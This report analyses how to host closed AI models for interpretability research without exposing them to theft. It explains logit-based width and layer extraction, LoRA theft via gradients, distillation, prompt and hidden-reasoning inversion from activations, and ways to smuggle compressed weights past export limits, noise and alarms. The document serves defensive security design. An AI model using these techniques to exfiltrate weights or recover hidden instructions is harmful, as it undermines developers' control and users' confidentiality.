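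Take a model with three possible tokens. For three different prompts it gives the scores (2, 1, 3), (4, −1, 3) and (0, 5, 5). The third score in each list is the sum of the first two, so two numbers are enough to describe each list, and the model's width (its number of activations per token) is probably 2. For real models, researchers stack thousands of score lists into a matrix and compute its rank, which is the smallest number of lists that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. The rank stops rising when it reaches the width. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and their estimate was within one of the true width for five of them. For the smallest GPT-2 they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

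The commercial APIs of early 2024 didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four unlikely tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's real first choice. They then read all five values and subtracted the bias from the four. If the first choice is "Paris" and "zebra" appears 4 points above it after a bias of 20, the real score of "zebra" is 16 points below that of "Paris". Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the full list of scores.

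They tried the method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

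OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the team not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. They estimated that the width was at most 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs could only have made the estimate too high. Other models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo used about as many at a time. This inference is weaker than the measurement, but it shows how a competitor could use a single leaked number to estimate a model's size.

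The copies of the final layer were incomplete. If a developer doubled every activation entering the final layer and halved every weight in it, the scores would stay the same, so nobody who sees only the scores could tell the two versions apart. Much more complicated changes can cancel out in the same way. Carlini and colleagues therefore recovered W multiplied by an unknown square matrix. For a model of width 8,192, that matrix has 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million, unknown entries.

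Readable activations remove this unknown. A researcher who has both the final activations x and the scores y they produced can solve y = Wx for W. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its final layer holds about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the model. Solving for them would require the activations and scores for 8,192 tokens, about 2.2 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. The requests would not look suspicious, because many ordinary experiments also save the last block's activations and the model's complete output.

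Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen final layer and no obvious way to extend their attack to the layers below it. The lack of an obvious extension is much less reassuring for a service that lets users read activations throughout the model.

### What the companies changed, and what later work adds

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the team suggested is to stop customers from using biases and log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Another is to add fake dimensions to the final layer, so that someone who sees only the scores overestimates the width.

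*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave customers log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models through workarounds. Commercial providers have therefore been withdrawing log-probabilities, which reveal far less about a model's internals than the activations and gradients NDIF's users would request.

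The 2025 paper also examines how much of the unknown matrix an outsider could recover from scores alone. Just before the final layer, nearly all current models rescale their activations to a fixed length, which puts them on a sphere. The final layer stretches this sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. If an outsider can fit the ellipse, only a rotation remains unknown, and specifying it takes about half as many numbers as specifying the matrix.

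Finlayson and colleagues fitted an ellipse for a model with a million weights and a width of 64. At larger sizes, both the price and the computation become prohibitive. At September 2025 prices, collecting the data would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-weight model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. They extrapolate that fitting the ellipse for a model of that size would then take thousands of years on their 64 processors, but tell readers to treat this estimate cautiously. An outsider would need about 34 million score lists for such a model, whereas someone who could also read the activations would need 8,192 and could solve the equations on an ordinary computer.

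The ellipse could also help users of a developer-run service check that they are studying the model they asked for. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the developer give the ellipse to a trusted third party, which could then check any list of scores without seeing the prompt or the rest of the weights. In their tests on open models, the method clearly identified the right model each time, and could distinguish Olmo 2 from a copy saved slightly earlier in its training. Researchers could use it to verify that the scores were genuine, but not that the activations from earlier layers were.

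### A closed model tuned from a known base

Many companies fine-tune an existing model. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. At rank 16, the two thin matrices for an 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix are 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together they have 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, compared with 67.1 million in the full matrix. A thief who can download the original model only needs to steal the thin matrices.

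One column and one row are enough to steal a rank-1 change to the 3-by-3 layer. Suppose the layer's original weights are public and a company has tuned them with such a change. A researcher sets x to (1, 0, 0) and reads the output (5, 5, 4). The first public column is (2, −1, 4), so the first column of the change is (3, 6, 0). The gradient of the first output with respect to x is (5, 0, 2), and the first public row is (2, 0, 1), so the first row of the change is (3, 0, 1). In a rank-1 change, every row is a multiple of the same list. The second row starts with 6, twice as much as the first, so it must be (6, 0, 2). The third starts with 0, so it must be all zeros.

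For the larger matrix, sixteen forward queries and sixteen gradient queries return 262,144 numbers, about half a megabyte. If C holds the changes in the outputs, R the changes in the gradients, and G the sixteen chosen gradients, the full change is C(GᵀC)⁻¹R. The thief doesn't need to know the rank in advance and can keep adding queries until the new answers are linear combinations of the old ones. If a model with 70 billion weights consisted entirely of matrices of this size, a rank-16 change to each would take up about 0.55 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights.

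This attack matters most for a company that has tuned an open-weight model and keeps the new weights secret. A model trained from scratch is safe from it unless an earlier version leaks. The shortcut also fails when full fine-tuning changes every weight independently. The attack is much less developed for outsiders who see only scores. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that outsiders might detect a LoRA update by comparing scores from before and after it, but left an efficient method to future work.

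### Copying a model without its weights

A competitor may not need the weights, because it could instead use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) treats distillation as a way to extract what a model does, separately from attacks that recover its parameters. Distillation produces an imitation with different weights, so the counting argument doesn't apply.

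Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These are Anthropic's own findings, published partly in support of export controls, and it doesn't report how much the three companies' models improved.

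If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, at about four bytes of text per token, 16 million of them would total about 64 gigabytes, and DeepSeek's share would be 0.6 gigabytes. Both figures are far below the 810 gigabytes of weights in a model like Llama 3.1 405B, so a limit set just below the size of the weights would not prevent distillation.

Any customer of the ordinary API can already collect answers, so NDIF wouldn't create this risk. A person who ran 480 experiments a day would need 74 years to match MiniMax's total, though a program could work much faster. A developer would probably worry more about who gets access. Anthropic says it has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-up organisations, the routes attackers most often use to set up fraudulent accounts. An academic service that offered access to Claude would look a lot like one of these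 routes.

It is much less certain whether activations would make distillation easier. Milli and colleagues found that training a copy on gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than training it on predictions, but they copied small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and language models may behave differently. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2024 that the full list of next-token probabilities is also useful for distillation, because it holds more information than the one token the model outputs.

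Activations hold even more data. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most 17 bits, while one layer of Llama 3.1 405B produces 16,384 activations per token, or 262,144 bits at 16 bits each. Much of this data may be useless to a copy with a different design, and it is hard to export because of its size. Saving one layer's activations for 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens would take about 524 terabytes, over 600 times the size of the weights. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, if of the same length, would take about 4.9 terabytes. Anyone able to export that much could take the weights instead, so activations would help a distiller only if they greatly reduced the number of answers needed.

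### Recovering prompts from activations

Activations also contain the text that produced them. Developers often put hidden instructions in front of a user's message, and some hide the model's written reasoning. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same final activations in a standard language model. The proof assumes smooth mathematical functions and doesn't cover deliberate rounding, but the paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models without a match.

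One method for recovering the prompt works because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker runs possible first tokens through the model until one reproduces the activations at the first position, then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position. The attacker uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) compares Nikolaou and colleagues' method with its own variant on GPT-2. The original method recovered all 100 ten-token prompts perfectly, at 0.65 seconds per token. The variant's fastest setting recovered only 35% of prompts from web pages and 10% from Wikipedia. Settings that searched longer and checked more candidates raised the web-page figure to 66.9% and then 97.5%. The variant mostly failed on common words such as conjunctions and prepositions,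 which reveal little about the content. Ten tokens is short, but each position is a separate search, so a longer prompt mainly takes more time.

Attackers have also had some success with larger systems. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes an attack on models split across several machines. In one example, the attack reconstructed a passage about a music video almost word for word, with mistakes mainly in grammar and capitalization.

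Słowikowski and Majewski assume that the attacker has the model's weights. On NDIF an attacker wouldn't need them, because the service would run the candidates. For a hidden prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, trying every possible token at each position would take at most about five million runs, and using gradients should greatly reduce that number. The server could compare the activations and return a single number for each run, so the attack would export almost no data.

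Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering hidden text requires the activations at every position of that text. If a service returned activations only for the researcher's own tokens, they would have no efficient method, although their proof implies that the activations at the last position still identify the whole prompt. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that an attacker could also often recover a hidden prompt from next-token probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) got better results by combining the probabilities from several steps of an answer. A developer that wants to keep its instructions secret would do better to host the model without them, even though it would then behave a little differently from the product. Hidden reasoning is harder to leave out, because the model produces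 it while it works. Distillers also want that reasoning, and Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's.

Other users' prompts are safe as long as isolation works, since nobody can read activations from someone else's run. The risk comes from results that researchers save and share. A team that ran confidential medical notes through a model might publish the activations, thinking this kept the notes private. Anyone who could run the same model could try to turn the activations back into text.

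Gradients can expose text in the same way. In the layer y = Wx, the gradient with respect to the weights has one row per output, and each row is a multiple of the input x. The gradient therefore reveals the activations that entered the layer, though it doesn't directly reveal W. Słowikowski and Majewski cite several attacks that reconstruct training text from gradients. A closed service would therefore have to store and delete activations and gradients under the same rules as the prompts they came from.

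## Which export limits would protect the model, and which experiments would they rule out?

An egress limit caps how much data users can take out of a service in a given time. In a footnote to his memo, Bau argues that such limits could protect very large closed models. He says researchers would need only "minimal data downloads", because nnsight lets them do their analysis on the server, while a thief would need the combined bandwidth of all users "for many months or years". He doesn't say how tight the limit should be, but for the theft of a trillion-weight model to take that long, all users together would have to be limited to roughly one gigabyte a day. Most standard experiments would fit within that limit if researchers left the raw activations on the server, but many now download them.

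*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits egress to protect its weights. Such a limit is attractive because it works the same way against every kind of attack, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out.

### How long a theft would take

A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. If each account can export 100 megabytes a day, one account would need 20,000 days to copy them, and a group of accounts would need proportionally less. A copy with four bits per weight would take a quarter of the time.

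| Accounts working together | Two bytes per weight (2 TB) | Four bits per weight (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 years | 14 years |
| 100 | 200 days | 50 days |
| 1,000 | 20 days | 5 days |

A limit of 100 megabytes per user therefore stops a lone thief but not a large group, or one person with many accounts. Anthropic attributed the distillation of Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that many accounts could copy the full 2 terabytes in a day. Fake accounts would be harder to create on NDIF, because it requires a US affiliation or collaborator and uses CILogin, which lets people sign in through their university. But a thief could get around this with stolen university passwords.

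Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a general formula for the number of days a theft takes:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the daily export per account, N the number of accounts, and s the share of the exported data that the thief can use for weights. For 100 accounts and a four-bit copy, T is (2 TB × 0.25) / (100 MB × 100 × 1), or 50 days.

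Brown and colleagues set s at 0.1 or less because they study a thief who has broken into a chatbot's server and has to hide the weights in ordinary-looking replies. On NDIF, s could be close to 1, because users routinely download long lists of numbers, and a list of stolen weights looks much like a list of activations.

The four-bit column is the safer guide for NDIF, even though isolation would keep researchers' code away from the weights. Code that can read a layer's inputs and outputs can solve for the weights in the sandbox, round them to four bits and export only the result. Even fewer bits may be enough. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight and, after some retraining, lost only 1.6 points on the MMLU exam. A 7-billion-weight model compressed to about 1.5 bits fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they retrained it on far less text. They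 suggest that larger models might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on tests of what the compressed model can do.

### What total limit the claim needs

Bau's claim is about the combined bandwidth of all users, so NDIF would have to cap total exports as well as each user's share. For a theft to take at least a year, the total could be at most 5.5 gigabytes a day for the two-byte copy, 1.4 gigabytes for the four-bit copy, and 0.4 gigabytes if a thief could compress the model to 1.15 bits per weight.

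If 1,000 active users shared 1.4 gigabytes a day equally, each would get 1.4 megabytes, about a seventieth of the 100 megabytes assumed above. NDIF could instead give everyone a small standard allowance and reserve part of the total for projects that apply for more.

A daily limit would only delay a patient thief, so a developer could also cap total exports by all users while its model is on the service. If that cap were 50 gigabytes, users working together could assemble at most a tenth of the four-bit copy. Part of a model is probably worth much less than the whole, as Brown and colleagues also assume.

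Without a lifetime total, the limit depends on someone noticing the theft. Bau assumes a "vigilant service provider". In Brown and colleagues' model, a thief escapes detection for T days with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection on any one day. They assume p is 0.1%, in which case a year-long theft succeeds 69% of the time. If p is 1%, it succeeds less than 3% of the time. Better monitoring could therefore protect the model more than a further cut in everyone's downloads.

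Even the daily total of 1.4 gigabytes would not protect smaller secrets. The rank-16 changes that turn a public 70-billion-weight model into a private one take up about 0.55 gigabytes, so they would fit within one day's total, though one user limited to 1.4 megabytes a day would need 13 months to export them. Exporting a model's width or hidden instructions would take almost no bandwidth, and distillation needs only the model's answers, so the developer would need other measures to guard against these.

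### Counting every way out

Data can leave the server in printed output and error messages as well as in the values that researchers save. According to NNsight's guide for AI coding agents, anything a remote experiment prints comes back to the researcher as log messages. The guide's example prints the average of a layer's activations, and the same command could print the activations themselves as text. A program can also put any text into an error message. NDIF would have to count all of this towards the limit, along with the text the model writes.

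The count must also stay accurate if someone breaks into the server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends that a server send a message only in reply to a matching request, so that malicious software on the server can't start sending data by itself.

A physical limit on bandwidth would be stronger still. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts rules for protecting advanced models from the most capable state hackers. It calls for a physical bandwidth limit on the zone that holds the weights, which would work even if every other protection failed. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks or similar media. For NDIF, 1.4 gigabytes a day is about 127 kilobits a second, a little more than twice the speed of a dial-up modem.

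Under the same draft, interpretability work that needs the weights happens inside the protected zone, as it would on NDIF. But every program in the zone must pass testing and be digitally signed before it runs, so a researcher who writes a new experiment every few minutes couldn't work this way. The draft is mainly meant for companies close to automating AI research, so a developer might accept weaker security for an older model.

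### How much data experiments produce

A closed model's dimensions are usually secret, so Llama 3.1 405B serves as the example. It has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and each activation value takes two bytes.

| Data saved | Size |
|---|---|
| One layer's activations for one token | 33 KB |
| One layer's activations for 1,000 tokens | 33 MB |
| All 126 layers' activations for 1,000 tokens | 4.1 GB |
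| Scores for every possible next token, at 1,000 positions | 257 MB |
| One layer's attention patterns for 1,000 tokens | 256 MB |
| One layer's activations for a billion tokens | 33 TB |

Attention patterns record how much each token draws on every earlier one. Their size grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the data.

A limit of 100 megabytes a day would let a researcher export one layer's activations for about 3,000 tokens, or several pages of text, while a limit of 1.4 megabytes a day would reduce that to 42 tokens.

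Training sparse autoencoders requires by far the most data, because they learn their features from a huge number of examples. One layer's activations for a billion tokens take up about 40 times as much space as the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B. Any limit high enough to export those activations would also allow someone to export the weights.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a project that produced a similar amount of data. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion weights. For a first analysis, it recorded one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. That is about 11 kilobytes per token, a third of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens are enough for smaller models, but even 25 million tokens from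 one layer of Llama would take up as much space as the model's weights.

### What has to leave the server

Most other methods reduce large amounts of activation data to a small result, and researchers can do that reduction on the server. The table compares what a researcher might save out of convenience with what the method requires. In the table, steering means adding a vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Gradient attribution means multiplying each activation by its gradient to estimate how much each token contributed to the answer.

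| Method and example | Convenient export | What has to leave | What the server could compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on 1,000 tokens, all layers | All activations: 4.1 GB | The top word at each layer and token: 0.5 MB | The final layer's scores and their ranking |
| Probe on 10,000 prompts, one layer, last token | Activations: 328 MB | One prediction per prompt: 10 KB | Training and testing the probe |
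| Activation patching at 126 layers and 20 positions | Full scores for each of 2,520 runs: 646 MB | One score difference per run: 10 KB | The score differences |
| Steering, with a 1,000-token answer | Full scores: 257 MB | The answer: about 4 KB | The steering vector and the answer |
| Gradient attribution on 1,000 tokens, all layers | All gradients: 4.1 GB | One score per layer and token: 0.5 MB | The products and their sums |
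| Sparse autoencoder, one layer, a billion tokens | Activations: 33 TB | Feature descriptions and test results: a few MB | Training, and the search for examples of each feature |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on | The add-on: 264 MB | Answers to 1,000 test questions: about 0.4 MB | Training and testing |

The add-on in the last row is a rank-16 LoRA for two square matrices in every layer.

With an allowance of 1.4 megabytes a day, a researcher could run over 130 of these patching experiments, or two complete logit-lens analyses of a 1,000-token text. Bau's claim about legitimate work therefore looks reasonable for these methods, if the researcher knows in advance what to calculate. But he doesn't test it, and "the full range" is too strong, because someone who wants to plot the activations in several ways, or try a new statistical method on them on their own computer, needs to export the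 activations themselves.

Some existing tools rely on exporting activations. lmprobe, a library for training probes, can fetch activations through NDIF and store them on the researcher's computer. It then contacts the server only for new prompts, so the researcher can repeat an analysis without waiting in the queue. With a closed model, the library would have to store the activations and train the probe on the server instead.

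### The cost of working on the server

nnsight already provides part of what this would require. In a session, later runs can use activations from earlier ones without the researcher saving them. NNsight's guide uses this to copy activations from one sentence about an athlete into another. Projects that last for weeks would also need private storage on the server that survives between requests.

A thief could use that storage to slowly collect a layer's inputs and outputs, then solve for the weights and export a compressed copy of them. To prevent this, the service would have to limit what each project could accumulate, or delete activations after a fixed time.

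Storing the activations to train a sparse autoencoder could take tens of terabytes. NDIF could avoid this by training the autoencoder as the model produces the activations and deleting them immediately, but then every new attempt would require running the model on the text again. Goodfire's system processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, 3 billion tokens take about 60 hours on one machine, or six hours on ten. NDIF's users take turns on one copy of the model, and NDIF describes the service as suitable for tasks that last a fraction of a second, so it would have to run such long jobs at quiet times or on another copy.

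Debugging would also become harder. Researchers often discover a mistake by looking at the numbers, such as a layer returning an array in an unexpected format. On their own computers they can pause an experiment and inspect any value, but doing this without limit on a closed model would be another way to export data. A service for closed models could offer summaries such as averages and ranges, and count them towards the limit. Researchers could also develop their code on a small open model first, as NDIF already encourages, though a method that works on Llama may fail on a model with a different design.

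### Whether trained tools may leave

A linear probe for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B has about 16,384 numbers and takes up 33 kilobytes. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features takes up about 4.3 gigabytes, or three days of the total allowance for all users. Neither is of much use without the model, because both need its activations as input. Researchers would mainly want to export these tools to publish them or let others check the results. They could do both without an export if the service stored each tool under a permanent name and let other approved researchers run it there.

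A probe also reveals the model's width, since it has one number per activation. A researcher's code could also write compressed copies of the model's weights into the file and call it a probe. The service could reduce this risk by training probes and autoencoders with its own program. Researchers would supply the prompts, labels and settings, but they couldn't use the program to test a new kind of autoencoder.

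A fine-tuned add-on is riskier to export because training fits it to the model's weights. It too works only with the original model. A developer would therefore have good reason to keep add-ons on the server.

### Other ways to limit what researchers receive

An export limit controls only how much data leaves. A developer could add rules about what the data contain and how users obtain them.

| Control | What it would make harder | How a thief might get around it | Research it would hinder |
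|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers only | Large exports | Many small requests | Maps of activations, attention patterns, shared tools |
| Rounding | Measuring weights precisely | Larger inputs or more prompts | Studies of very small effects |
| Random noise | Measuring weights precisely | Larger inputs or more prompts | Studies of single prompts or small effects |
| Blocked layers | Solving for one layer at a time | Solving for several layers together, if this is possible | Studies of single neurons or exact locations |
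| No freely chosen activations | Reading weights directly with ones and zeros | Solving equations from ordinary prompts | Steering with artificial vectors |
| Logs and alarms | Long or repetitive thefts | Spreading the work over many accounts | Little, but staff could see unpublished ideas |
| Human review of results | Large or unusual exports | Hiding data in plausible results | Quick exploratory work |

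If each experiment could return only one four-byte number, a researcher who ran 480 experiments a day would export 1.9 kilobytes daily. A thousand such researchers would need about 700 years to export a four-bit copy of the trillion-weight model. The service would have to limit the number of experiments too, because a program can send far more requests than a person. The one-number limit could allow patching and many safety tests, but it would prevent most open-ended exploration. It also wouldn't protect hidden prompts, since one similarity score per guess is enough to recover them.

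*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes something similar for text. The most capable model would answer a limited number of short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. This works for text because the weaker model can already write most of the reply. An open model can't already produce most of a closed model's activations.

### Why noise and rounding help less than they seem to

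Adding random noise to the model's answers, or rounding them, would protect the weights only if the service also limited the size of the activations that researchers can set. If the noise is about 0.1, a researcher who sets the toy model's two activations to 1 and 0 might read its first output weight, 0.5, as 0.4 or 0.6. But setting the first activation to 100 instead gives 50, give or take about 0.1, and dividing by 100 gives the weight to within about 0.001. Rounding the answer to a whole number fails for the same reason.

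Real layers don't all behave this simply, but a researcher can also repeat a prompt and average the answers. If the noise is different each time, averaging 100 answers cuts the error to a tenth. The service could add the same noise every time a prompt is repeated, but the researcher could then combine equations from many different prompts. And a thief who plans to round the weights to four bits doesn't need very accurate answers.

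The service would also have to add the noise before the activations reached the sandbox. If the researcher's code there receives exact activations, it can solve for the weights and send them out in a form that survives noise added later, for example with 0 for one binary digit and 1,000 for the other. Adding the noise before the sandbox would affect every later calculation.

How much the noise would hurt honest researchers depends on the experiment. Averaging over 1,000 prompts cuts the noise to about a thirtieth of its level on a single prompt, so it would barely affect a comparison of two large groups. But if a patching experiment changes a score by 0.05 on one prompt, noise of 0.1 would hide the effect. Rounding activations from 16 bits to 8 might be a better compromise than adding noise, because it would halve the size of a download and might not affect many probes.

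### Blocked layers, alarms and watermarks

The service could let researchers read the model at only some points. If it allowed one point every ten layers, the export would fall from 4.1 gigabytes for all layers to about 0.4 gigabytes, and a thief would have to work out ten layers at once. A patching experiment could then show that the model retrieves a fact somewhere between layers 40 and 50, but not which layer or neuron is responsible.

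Forbidding freely chosen activations, such as lists of ones and zeros, would rule out fewer experiments. Researchers could still copy activations between real prompts and steer the model with differences between those activations. This rule works best together with blocked layers, because ordinary prompts can also reveal a layer's weights.

Alarms should be based on the combined activity of all accounts. In Llama 3.1 405B, solving for the weights of a layer with 16,384 inputs takes 16,384 input-output pairs, and 100 accounts could each collect 164 of them without attracting attention. The service could count the pairs collected for every layer and stop further access well before the total reached 16,384. It would have to count the pairs that enter the sandboxes as well as those that leave, because code inside a sandbox can compress the information before exporting it.

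Some protections change the model itself. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, but this increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10%. They had better results with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when someone copied them. It survived brief further training, though they didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. Putting a distinct watermark in the copy given to NDIF wouldn't prevent theft, but it could help a developer tell later whether a stolen model had come from there.

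### People checking the results

National statistical offices have long dealt with a similar problem. Many let approved researchers analyse confidential records about people or companies inside a secure system, and staff check the results before releasing them. Staff might reject a table if one cell describes so few people that a reader could identify them.

This works partly because the checkers know what a dangerous result looks like. An NDIF reviewer would have no rule for spotting one in a list of 16,384 activations, which could contain encoded weights without looking unusual. The reviewer could still check whether a file was the right size, whether it matched the researcher's stated purpose, and whether rerunning the approved program produced the same file.

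NDIF would also have far more results to check, since one user could produce 480 in a day, whereas a statistical researcher may need to export only a few final tables. NDIF could automatically release small results within the export limit and have staff check only large ones, such as a sparse autoencoder or a set of activations for publication. Researchers would then wait for approval once or twice in a project instead of every few minutes.

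### Current limits and the evidence on lost research

NDIF's general documentation doesn't state a limit on the size of results or how long experiments can run. This includes its question-and-answer and sign-up pages, as of April 2026, and the September 2025 guide to its server code. The public service may still enforce limits, since some cap on running time would be normal on shared machines.

The best measurement of server-side work covers only activation patching. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals and found that returning score differences instead of activations saved time, with no disadvantage to the researcher. They didn't report a similar comparison for probes, gradients or sparse autoencoders, or test how an export limit, rounding or noise would change a study's conclusions.

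The AuditBench results suggest that auditors might lose little, since the three best tools needed only text from the model. Researchers who develop new interpretability methods would probably lose more, because they often don't know which calculation they need until they have looked at the activations. NDIF could estimate the loss for both groups by counting the experiments in its records that would exceed 1.4 megabytes a day and asking the current users who ran them whether they needed the extra data.

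## What would a developer, the host and researchers have to agree on?

NDIF needs few agreements for the models it hosts now. The models' licences allow NDIF to run them, NDIF gives researchers a free key, and developers who want to approve users themselves do so on Hugging Face.

A closed model has no such licence, so the developer, the host and the researchers would need a contract. Bau mentions one term, a ban on extracting the weights. Most of the others would have to settle a conflict between the developer, which wants to control its model, and the researchers, who want to study it freely.

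### Contracts that already exist

Developers have agreed to let government institutes test their models, but the terms are mostly secret. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI that set a framework for its access to major new models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST refused to release the memorandums because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

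The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release, but the announcement doesn't include the contracts.

A more useful public text is NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, a template for developers who submit a chatbot to ARIA, the agency's programme for measuring the risks and impacts of AI. The template covers publication, records, deletion and liability. It doesn't cover weights or activations, because the model stays on the developer's servers and NIST receives only the software and credentials it needs to connect.

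A contract for NDIF would involve more organisations, including Northeastern, NCSA and the New England Research Cloud, which hosts the web front end (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., acknowledgements). Under the template, NIST remains responsible for work it gives to contractors. Northeastern could accept similar responsibility, but it doesn't control NCSA, so a developer that deposited its weights there would probably also want a direct agreement with the University of Illinois.

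Each researcher's university should also sign. It can discipline someone who breaks the rules, and a graduate student couldn't pay for serious damage.

### Which version, and for how long

Researchers need the model to stay the same, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that has changed. But the developer may want to change it when someone discovers a danger. Bau lists automatic updates as an advantage of a shared service, but an update halfway through a study could make the results useless. The NIST template requires the chatbot to start every session in the same state, which can't change during the project.

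NDIF could keep the weights fixed and make urgent safety changes in the filters around the model. It could also attach a fingerprint of the weights to each result, so that other teams would know which version produced it.

Either side can end the NIST agreement with 30 days' notice, which would be too short for most research on internals. A team might run experiments for six months, write for two, and wait another four for reviewers, who then ask for another experiment. The team would need the same model a year after it started. The developer could instead promise access for a minimum period and list the few reasons it could withdraw earlier.

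### Who gets in

A developer would want to keep out its competitors' employees and anyone who had broken its rules. But if it could refuse applicants without giving a reason, it could also refuse its critics. The published research might then make the model look better than it is.

An independent panel could choose the users using written criteria. The developer could object within ten working days, but only for a reason on an agreed list, such as the applicant's paid work for a competitor. The panel would then decide, and would publish the number of objections and the reasons for them. NDIF can already check that applicants belong to a university, but it would also need to know which project they wanted to work on and who else would use their key.

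The government may also influence who can study a model. In June 2026, one AI developer released its new models first to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. The government had asked for this limited release, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq. If such requests became routine, an academic panel might have little say over who could study a new model.

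### Which experiments they may run

NIST's template allows it to use the developer's software only for the research project described in an appendix. This works for a planned test, but researchers who explore a model's internals often change their plans after seeing the first results. A contract for NDIF could approve a broad question, such as how the model represents the user's age, and a set of permitted operations. The researchers could then write new experiments without asking for approval again.

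The contract would also need to forbid certain uses, including training a competing model and trying to read other people's work. A ban on extracting weights is hard to write because many honest projects would collect enough activations and scores to solve for a model's final layer. The contract should therefore forbid researchers from calculating the weights, and the service's technical limits should control how much data they collect.

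Any ban should include an exception for security research. Carlini and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models with the company's permission, and their work led to better defences. An absolute ban would prevent NDIF's users from doing similar work for the developer's benefit.

Researchers may also break a rule by accident, for instance if a new experiment reveals more about a layer than anyone expected. Some software companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith. A model developer could make the same promise to researchers who followed the agreed procedure and reported the problem promptly. It should also promise not to close their accounts on its ordinary API, which they may need for other work.

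### Who sees the experiments

The host has to keep records to detect theft and misuse. Under the NIST template, NIST records every conversation with the chatbot, and the developer may record them too. That would be a problem for safety tests, whose questions should stay secret from the developer.

If the weights were on NDIF's machines, the developer wouldn't need to see the experiments. The host could keep the records and send the developer only totals, such as how much data each team had exported. If an alarm or complaint suggested abuse, a named person at the host could show the developer the relevant requests and inform the researcher.

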